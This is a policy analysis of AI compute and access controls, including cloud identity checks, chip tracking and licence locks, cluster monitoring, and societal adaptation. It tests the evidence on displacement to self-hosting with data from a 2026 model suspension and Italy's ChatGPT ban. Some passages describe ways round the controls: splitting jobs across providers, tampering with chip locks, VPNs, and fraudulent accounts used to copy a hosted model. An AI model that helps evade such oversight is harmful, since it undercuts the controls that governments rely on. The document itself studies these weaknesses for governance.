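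Customers could try to evade the checks by splitting a large job among several cloud companies, much as bank customers split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim suggest that the companies share information to catch this, using methods that protect customers' privacy. Companies may also ignore the rules if regulators don't enforce them. US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

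The scheme covers frontier training, so it would not detect someone who lost access to a hosted model and rented a few chips to run an open-weight one. Heim and colleagues also give cloud companies the task of protecting model weights from theft. This matters for self-hosting because a stolen model can run on private servers just as a published one can.

Heim and Egan's comment to the US Commerce Department, submitted in December 2023, compares renting out computing power with selling chips abroad:

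| What a government can control | When a company sells chips | When a company rents out computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Only the first destination | Yes, if the provider checks its users |
| User | Only the first buyer | Yes, through repeated identity checks |
| Purpose | No | In part, because the provider sees how much each customer uses |
| Changes after the deal | No | Yes, the provider can limit or end access at any time |

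Heim and Egan therefore opposed a blanket ban on renting cloud computing to Chinese customers. The United States could let these customers rent, monitor how much they used, and cut them off if a serious risk appeared, which it could not do with chips it had already exported.

### When renting becomes harder than buying

Customers also have a reason to avoid renting chips if their access can be ended at any time, just as users of a hosted model have a reason to keep a fallback. A company that saw a 5 percent chance of a cut-off costing it $2 billion would pay up to $100 million extra to own its chips. Identity checks that cost $1 million would hardly affect its choice. These figures are hypothetical, but the threat of a cut-off probably leads more customers to buy their own chips than identity checks do.

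Heim and Egan warn that a blanket ban on rentals would shift demand to less regulated countries and give China more reason to build its own supply. If the United States acted alone, American cloud companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners to escape the rules. Heim and Egan think data-protection laws and the advantages of a nearby data centre will limit the shift in demand at first.

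Heim and Egan's answer is to keep the rules narrow. Only customers above a high threshold would face checks, and only listed organisations would lose access. Every six months the government would collect figures on how much computing power each region rents below the threshold, to spot changes early. It would also persuade other major data-centre countries to adopt similar rules. If developers still left for places with laxer rules, they say, that might justify tougher export controls on chips. This fallback is weak by their own account, because they consider export controls less precise than controls on cloud computing.

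These researchers say less about customers who leave the cloud for their own chips. Egan and Heim leave open whether to extend the cloud checks to hardware sellers and companies' in-house computing, for which they think the government would probably need new legal authority. Heim and colleagues argue more firmly that an AI company should not escape oversight by treating its computing power as internal.

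This gap may not matter much for the largest developers, because anyone who buys 48,000 chips is easy to find. Smaller customers could be harder to find, but a high threshold gives them no reason to move to their own machines. But as *The Closing Window* points out, governments will have to lower the threshold once developers can train dangerous models with less computing power. Each reduction extends the controls to customers with smaller jobs, which are easier to move.

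## The cases for wider controls and for preparing society instead

Governments that expect controls to push some users onto their own machines can extend those controls to the chips, clusters of chips and published weights that self-hosting depends on. Or they can accept that dangerous capabilities will spread, and work on limiting the damage. Supporters of both approaches think controls do push some users to self-host, and many would combine the two. They disagree mostly about which one governments can rely on.

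In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, criticises a proposal for wider controls by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would lock down the weights of any model that people could badly misuse, and technical safeguards would make it harder for attackers to get help from a model.

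Restricting the release of weights is the most direct of these measures, because people can't self-host a new model that nobody publishes. But the restriction has to apply in every country with a competitive developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A US-only ban on publishing weights would be weaker still, since Chinese companies already publish theirs.

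### Controls built into chips

A private server has no cloud company that can check who is using it, so any control has to come from inspectors or from the hardware itself. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or limit computing power, as of April 2026. A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering work but no basic research, while one that "requires R&D" looks plausible but has no working prototype. The table shows some of these ratings, along with a judgement of whether each mechanism would work on a private server.

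| Type | Mechanism | Stage in April 2026 | Works on a private server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now | No |
| Reporting | Monitoring of electricity use | Deployable now, for coarse detection | Only at large sites |
| Reporting | A meter on the chip that counts operations | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Location | Software that times a chip's replies | Near-term | Yes |
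| Usage limit | A licence that the chip needs to keep running | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Usage limit | A cap on the speed of links between chips | Speculative | Yes, but only against clusters |

The reporting methods that work today mostly don't cover private servers. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and software can access them through the chip's firmware. A more secure design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, which erases its secret keys if someone breaks in. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Existing chips would need retrofitting.

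Location verification is closer. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Chip tracking has advanced since Ansari's ratings. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 graphics processors. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders that week cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion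 in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The version a House committee passed in March would also require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

These measures target smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The measures would do little about self-hosting in general, because a chip in a permitted country passes the check whatever model it runs.

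Usage limits would go further. In one design, each chip has an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and the owner must regularly obtain a new signed licence to top it up. Without a new licence, the chip stops working or, in another design, drops to 1 percent of its normal performance.

The owner of a private server physically holds the chip and can attack its lock. Ansari argues that an imperfect lock is enough if evading it costs companies and criminal groups more than complying, and if tampering by a state leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Even a state would struggle to modify thousands of chips one by one. This standard suits a treaty on frontier training, which takes thousands of chips, but someone who only wants to run a model has to defeat the lock on just a handful.

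### Monitoring clusters of more than 16 chips

Several researchers want an international body to oversee computing power. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes legal limits on AI computation, with hardware that reports its computation directly to an international agency. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligent AI, have drafted a much stricter agreement that the United States and China would lead.

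The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 took, and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. But three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Owners could keep their chips, though some might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

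The limit is based on the training thresholds. Under optimistic assumptions, an evader with 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper one of 10²⁴. A smaller limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

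The case for wider controls, applied consistently, leads to this, because developers can move to any useful cluster that escapes monitoring. But Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the clusters that need monitoring would keep getting smaller. At that rate, about five H100s could do the work of 16 after one year, and a single chip would be more than enough after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore also want to restrict research into better AI algorithms, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

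Even this agreement would allow much self-hosting. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at their original precision, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a company could legally run the model without monitoring. For models whose weights are already public, Scher and colleagues would ban only further training of more than 10²³ operations, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards. Their plan relies on preventing developers from training the next generation of models. Scher and colleagues say that if developers first train a model that is dangerous to run, governments will also have to control use, with more invasive measures.

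### What wider controls would cost

Toner's main objection is that controls on a fixed capability must become more invasive as the capability gets cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that each year, building a bomb took less uranium, and the uranium needed less enrichment. Governments could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

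Small organisations would bear part of the burden. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues warn in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controls set at a fixed level of capability would cover ever smaller developers and perhaps eventually individual citizens. Ansari cites a similar warning that lowering thresholds to catch attacks with very small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. A university laboratory with three servers already exceeds Scher and colleagues' limit, and its staff would have to deal with inspectors or work remotely.

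Wider controls also concentrate power. A government that can switch off chips abroad has leverage over every country that imports them, and Ansari expects many states to refuse this arrangement. Within a country, large AI companies could use their influence over the rules to hold back smaller competitors and open-source research. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the demands would keep growing, from controls on chip exports to licences for each model and limits on open weights. They ask supporters of such controls to say where the restrictions would stop.

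Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligent AI that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious reply for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does little to justify monitoring small clusters to someone whose main worry is hackers.

### Preparing for capabilities that spread

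Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a frontier model reaching a capability and that capability becoming widely accessible. Supporters of access controls also value this delay, but she treats its end as a deadline for defensive work. She supports modest efforts to lengthen the buffer, such as waiting before releasing open-weight equivalents of new models. Better forecasting also helps, since defenders who know which capabilities are coming can start work before the frontier model exists.

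Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps: someone develops a capability, others gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Access and compute controls act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three through avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a weapons company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen information is less useful (remedy).

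These measures work wherever the model runs. If they halve the harm from malicious emails, they do so whether the emails come from hosted or self-hosted models. Users may keep moving to self-hosting at the same rate, but each one who moves does less damage.

For cyberattacks, the usual proposals are to find and patch software flaws faster, detect intrusions and plan for recovery. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been better than humans at finding flaws for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition to a networked world was still painful, and that teenagers brought down major websites. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids, which often can't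 test their own systems.

In biology, governments can act on the physical steps between a model's advice and an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Toner also suggests disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many pathogens.

People who expect AI capabilities to spread may still want more control. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that rules built around huge data centres will miss models that are small, hidden, augmented with other tools, trained across scattered machines or published as open weights. Kembery cites a projection that training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029. Kembery still proposes rules on access, privacy-protecting oversight of decentralised computing and tighter security for sensitive information,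 while warning against over-regulation. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls.

There is little evidence that preparation works against AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope, beginning with a definition of the shock it should withstand, but measuring readiness does not prove that the defences will hold. Preparation is also politically harder than imposing a restriction on a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, at which the US federal government has a poor record.

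### When defence may not catch up

Scher and colleagues think some technologies, such as biological weapons, will permanently favour the attacker because attacks are cheap and defence is close to impossible. Even in cybersecurity, where defenders might eventually win, attackers could strike first. Scher and colleagues also expect superintelligent AI to enable new kinds of weapon that nobody has prepared for.

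Toner accepts much of this, including that the buffer might be too short or that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation far better at hacking. If several threats arrive within a few years, she thinks society's chances are poor. Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful about biology, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill that no model can supply. Screening is therefore worthwhile, but it might not stop a determined and skilled group.

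Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions give defenders a few months at most, while overhauling a hospital network or building vaccine factories can take years. If they are right, the delay is too short for this work, and defenders must begin it long before a dangerous model appears.

The two sides disagree less about superintelligence than their conclusions suggest. Toner limits her argument to human misuse and says she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape control. She thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight graphics processors in a basement, but are a more realistic way to limit who can build the largest clusters.

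### The disputed questions of fact

Critics of controls, defenders of controls and supporters of resilience also weigh liberty and risk differently, but much of their disagreement comes down to these questions:

1. When users lose a hosted model, how many turn to self-hosting, and how many use a rival's hosted model or give up?
2. For which tasks is an open-weight model good enough, and how long does it take to match a new frontier model?
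3. Can developers train frontier models outside large data centres?
4. Are the people who move mostly ordinary customers or mostly dangerous ones, and how much could providers see of what they did before?
5. Did earlier controls on dual-use technology delay its spread, or did they mainly encourage foreign rivals?
6. Which rules can governments enforce against a private server, and at what cost to privacy?
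7. How fast can defenders patch systems, screen orders and detect attacks, and for which harms would they still be too late?

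## What users did when access to hosted models was cut

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, then one of the strongest hosted models, and Anthropic responded by shutting it down for everyone. The companies OpenRouter and Ramp publish figures on which AI services their customers use or pay for. These figures give some evidence of what people used instead, but they don't cover models run on private servers. An Italian ban on ChatGPT, restrictions on Chinese customers and research on prices provide some further evidence.

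### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June to offer the public the capabilities of Mythos 5, its most powerful model for cybersecurity work. Three days later, Anthropic received a government directive that barred every foreign national from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

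CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it would otherwise have had to screen all its users to find the foreign ones. Its other models stayed available. A provider that already knew its customers' nationalities could have kept serving the Americans, so identity checks might have made this control much less disruptive.

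The government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow one, which found minor software flaws that other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the order prevented little harm, and even a modest number of users moving to less supervised models could have cancelled the benefit.

In late June the government let about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a July study of the episode, reports that Fable 5 came back with a weekly usage cap, a switch to paying by credits, and automatic fallback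 to the older Opus 4.8 for coding and debugging.

OpenAI faced a different control. According to the news agency AFP, it agreed to let the government approve every customer for its new model, GPT-5.6. Customers kept the models they were already using but could no longer assume they would get the next one.

Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music software company, told AFP that Fable 5 was "almost like a drug" and that the shutdown made him see open models as an alternative. But customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and few businesses could have built much on it. The research firm Forrester judged Anthropic's direct losses to be limited for this reason. Customers could also still use Anthropic's second-best model, so the shutdown shows how people respond to losing only a provider's newest model. Losing all of a provider's models would probably push more of them away.

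### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies through a single API. Its customers can easily switch models and name a fallback in case their first choice is unavailable, so they probably switch more readily than most developers. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market for running language models.

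Companies host the open-weight models that customers use through OpenRouter, so a rise in open-weight traffic there does not show a rise in self-hosting. Models run on private servers generate no OpenRouter traffic.

AFP reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 percent to 33 percent between January and June. It presented this figure in a story about the crackdown, which makes it easy to assume that the crackdown caused the fall. The weekly figures in *Quantitative Analysis* suggest otherwise. They give each company's share of tokens in customers' requests, in percent:

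| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | These three together | MiniMax | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 3.4 | 33.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 released, then suspended) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 32.3 | 15.6 | 0 |
| 16–22 | 17.7 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 29.7 | 11.6 | 4.7 |
| 23–29 | 17.6 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 11.3 | 6.7 |

The three American companies had already fallen to 33 percent in the week before Fable 5 came out. The order therefore cannot explain the fall from 55 percent, unless the two sets of figures measure very different things. At most, it contributed to the further 3 or 4 points they lost by the end of June.

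*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM, the model family from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the usage Anthropic lost. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. The 15 June issue of the newsletter TLDR AI, *Anthropic Fable shutdown, GLM-5.2, OpenRouter Fusion* (2026), listed both events. A cheap and capable new model would have attracted users even if Fable 5 had stayed online.

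The changes in market share look much more like the effect of a popular new product than of customers leaving to avoid American restrictions. From the week of the order to the end of June, Anthropic's share fell by 15 percent, or 3.1 percentage points. Google's fell by 16 percent, although the government had not restricted its models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, lost 4.3 percentage points. OpenAI gained share, although its newest model needed government approval for each customer. If customers had been avoiding American restrictions, Google and MiniMax should have done better than Anthropic.

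Daily traffic also shows that developers did not rush to GLM as soon as Fable 5 disappeared. In early June, customers sent GLM-5.1, the older model, about 63 billion tokens a day. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the order, they sent it 50 billion. Traffic rose to 231 billion on Tuesday, the date that *Quantitative Analysis* gives for GLM-5.2's announcement, and to 345 billion on Wednesday. By Friday most of this traffic had moved to GLM-5.2. Nobody has established whether developers switched to GLM-5.1 by hand or their software fell back on it automatically.

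These daily figures also show an error in the weekly table. The published version gives all GLM models together a share of zero in the first two weeks, although GLM-5.1 was used every day in that period. The row fits GLM-5.2 alone, so it is labelled that way above. With GLM-5.1 included, the family's share rose from a little over 1 percent in the week of the order to about 7 percent at the end of June, a gain closer to 6 points than 7.

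A second oddity affects Anthropic's measured decline. The shares of the eight companies in the full table add up to almost exactly 100 percent in the first two weeks, even though OpenRouter carries models from many others. By the last week they add up to only 95 percent. Recalculating each week's shares among these eight companies alone puts Anthropic at 18.5 percent at the end of June, just below the 19.1 percent it had before Fable 5 existed.

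### How much of Anthropic's traffic left

By far the largest group of customers stayed with Anthropic during the suspension. In its last full week, Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, all through its other models because Fable 5 was offline. That was 5 percent less than in the week when it launched Fable 5, but over a fifth more than in the week before the launch.

Anthropic's share of total traffic gives a rough limit on how many users left. Total traffic grew during June, so the estimate assumes that Anthropic would have kept a constant share of it without the order. By the end of the month, Anthropic's traffic was 8 percent lower than it would have been at its pre-launch share, and 15 percent lower than at its launch-week share, which curiosity about the new model had probably inflated.

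These losses come to between half a trillion and one trillion tokens a week, while customers were sending GLM-5.2 about 2.1 trillion. Even if every missing request had gone to GLM-5.2, most of that model's traffic would have come from elsewhere. Had the requests all gone to private servers instead, Anthropic could still have monitored at least 85 percent of its expected OpenRouter traffic.

The estimate is rough because the shutdown affected all Fable 5 customers. If Anthropic had blocked only foreigners, researchers could have compared them with Americans who kept access. The estimate also covers less than three weeks. At the baseline rate Commey assumes for ordinary defenders, only about 3 percent of blocked users would find an adequate substitute within 18 days. A company that decided in June to buy its own servers might well have had nothing running when access returned.

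### The longer decline

Before the order, open-weight models had already been gaining share on OpenRouter for months. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that their share of tokens stayed below 30 percent in 2025. By 2 June 2026, it was 69 percent of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

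Tunguz notes that use of open models jumps when developers release new ones, and that each cluster of releases leaves traffic higher than before. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) credits Chinese laboratories with nearly tripling OpenRouter's volume since March. Giveaways also contributed. The chart *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* excludes one Xiaomi model for two weeks in March and April because the company was offering it free.

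Token counts also overstate the commercial shift, because open models cost much less per token. In April, Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first by spending but only about fourth by tokens. Anthropic's share of tokens that month was about 12 percent, down from about 25 percent a year earlier.

The decline in share continued after the government lifted the controls. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates from OpenRouter's data that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI made up 62 percent of traffic in one January week and 23 percent in the week of 20 July. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and open models still had a price advantage. Both could explain some of this decline, so critics of controls can't attribute all of it to lasting damage to customers' trust.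 Use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled over the same six months, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but their share fell because the rest of the market grew much faster.

### What businesses paid for

Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, publishes an index of its customers' spending on AI. The index draws on billing data from 70,000 companies, according to Willison (2026). It counts businesses and dollars, so it gives much less weight to developers running huge volumes through cheap models than OpenRouter's data does.

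*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, among businesses that paid for AI, the share paying serving platforms to run open-weight models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July. Some of the additional businesses must have signed up before the order.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5 percent, and OpenAI's rose slightly to 39.7 percent. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company. A business can pay for several services, so many of the new platform customers may have added an open model while keeping a closed one. These customers are also better prepared to leave if access is cut again, which would fit the critics' view that unpredictable controls lead firms to arrange fallbacks.

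Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of what they spent there. Kharazian thinks most businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. If so, losing Fable 5 for 18 days didn't matter to most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol made up a quarter of the tokens they bought from OpenAI, so the government's approval process did not keep that model out of ordinary businesses for long.

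Some companies did start using open models for work they had previously given to closed ones. Thomson Reuters built an in-house model, based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, to review documents that Claude had handled. The legal technology company Harvey, which had earlier customised models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, trained its new model on top of Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters' technology chief, Joel Hron, said that a specialised open model could do good work at lower cost. That reason would apply even if the government had not intervened over Fable 5.

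Ramp's figures miss self-hosting for a different reason from OpenRouter's. In Ramp's figures, a business that rents machines to run an open model looks like any other cloud customer, and one that buys servers looks like any other hardware buyer. The index also mainly covers American businesses, while the order was aimed at foreigners, who have more reason to expect another cut-off and may have responded more strongly.

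### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Neighbouring countries kept access, so economists could use them as a comparison group. The Fable 5 shutdown has no such group.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared activity from Monday to Thursday in the week before Italy's ban took effect and the week after, and checked whether it changed more in Italy than in Austria, France and Spain. The effects of events common to all four countries, such as the approach of Easter, should cancel out.

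The ban had no significant effect on Italian programmers' overall output, although they closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and requests for changes). Less experienced programmers briefly became more productive, and were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on GitHub on the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing them down, but could not rule out that ChatGPT had merely distracted them.

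The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), analysed about 8,000 users and reported a more alarming result, that output fell by around 50 percent for two working days. It measured output by new software releases, which are rare, and the fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest.

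Many Italians turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, to get around the block. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were about 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than predicted from searches in other EU countries. The effect faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed.

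Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. Use of its ordinary entry points hardly changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by 9 to 10 percent over the week. That percentage is relative to the number of Italians already using those entry points, so it does not measure the share of ChatGPT's users who evaded the ban.

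Evasion makes losing access look less harmful than it is. Suppose losing ChatGPT cuts a programmer's output by 10 percent, but 30 percent of programmers get around the block and lose no output. Average output across all the programmers then falls by only 7 percent. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, uses only the first week of data to limit this problem.

Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN were still using a hosted model that OpenAI could monitor, even if OpenAI recorded the wrong country for them. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, also stayed available. Because these options were so easy to use, few people had any reason to set up their own model, and the open models of early 2023 were far weaker than today's. The Italian case is good evidence that users react within days, but we can't infer much from it about how many would choose self-hosting now.

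### Restrictions on Chinese customers

Chinese customers have faced open-ended restrictions, whereas Italians lost access for a month. OpenAI withdrew its API from China in 2024, and Anthropic extended its restrictions to Chinese-owned companies in 2025. These customers could use hosted models from Chinese companies, so losing American ones did not force them to self-host.

Some users apparently kept using the American models anyway. The best-known case is the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to Chinese laboratories in February 2026. Taboga adds that Anthropic traced about 3.4 million of the accounts' 16 million exchanges to Moonshot AI. Those exchanges focused on coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning, the areas in which Moonshot later reported Kimi K3's best results. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained Kimi K3 on data from such exchanges, and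 no court has ruled on the accusations.

Customers without the means to create thousands of accounts can sometimes buy access from unauthorised resellers.

If the accusations are true, this kind of evasion could increase self-hosting later. A laboratory that copies a hosted model's skills into an open-weight model gives every other blocked user a better substitute. Taboga doubts that copying works well for long tasks. A model trained to imitate another learns what to do when everything goes well, but gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps, it will make at least one in 63 percent of 100-step tasks. Providers can also hide their models' intermediate reasoning, the most useful material for copying.

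### How readily customers switch over price

Most restrictions are milder than a ban. An identity check or a waiting period makes a hosted model less attractive, much as a higher price would, so research on prices gives some idea of how customers might respond.

Customers have long had a strong financial reason to choose open models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. In data from May to September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. Yet closed models accounted for about 80 percent of tokens and, according to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, 96 percent of revenue.

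Taboga attributes this loyalty partly to the work of switching, since a business may have connected a model to its databases, set up permissions for it, and written tests around its behavior. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also want a supplier they can hold to a contract, which they don't get by downloading a model. But a large enough saving can outweigh these concerns. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

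Economists measure such responses as elasticities, the percentage change in use for each 1 percent change in price. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity just above one when several companies sold the same model at different prices. A seller that raised its price by 10 percent would therefore lose a little over 10 percent of its traffic for that model, which is surprisingly little given that customers could buy the identical model elsewhere.

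OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), compared different models and found an even weaker relationship between price and use, in which a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more users, so this comparison probably understates how much customers care about price.

The estimate most relevant to displacement comes from a student paper, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026). Lisk used weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate where demand goes when one product's price changes. If a closed product became 10 percent more expensive, use of another closed product would rise by about 1.3 percent, and use of an open one by less than 0.1 percent. Substitution within each group was about 15 times as strong as between the groups, with a plausible range of 10 to 49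 times.

That would reassure defenders of controls, because it suggests that people who find one closed model too troublesome mostly choose another closed one. But Lisk sorted the products into open and closed before estimating anything, so part of the divide may be between cheap and expensive models. Open models also had only a quarter of the tokens in his data. By June they had well over half, so the divide between the two groups of customers had probably weakened.

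Demirer and colleagues also found that most businesses were poorly prepared to switch models. In any given month, more than half used a single model, and most of those that used several sent over 90 percent of their requests to one. AFP's interviewees said this had changed by mid-2026. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, said that among large companies "no one buys only one" supplier's models any more.

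None of these studies can predict how customers would respond to a complete cut-off rather than a price rise. A customer who stays after a 10 percent increase shows only that moving would cost more than the increase. When the model disappears, everyone who depended on it has to choose something else, including those who valued it most and would never have left over price.

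## Whether a self-hosted model can replace a hosted one

Someone who loses access to a hosted model can replace it by self-hosting only if an open-weight model can do the same work, they can get hardware that runs it, and they can afford to run it. This may be easy for a lawyer who summarises contracts on a desktop computer, but it may not be for a company whose AI agents write software through the night.

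### How far open models trail the frontier

The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

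Epoch calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the highest-scoring open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treated the closed model as not significantly better if the open one beat it in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

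Epoch's 5 percent test is generous. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But the uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it might also pass the test against Gemini 3 Pro. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

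The gap in points gives a slightly longer estimate. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a rise of 8 points takes about seven months. Epoch also warns that leading companies sometimes don't release their best models, which would make the true gap larger.

An open model's lag can look short just after the frontier has jumped ahead, because the lag is measured only from the release of the model it has matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But on the index used for that comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Anthropic's new Fable 5 scored 60.

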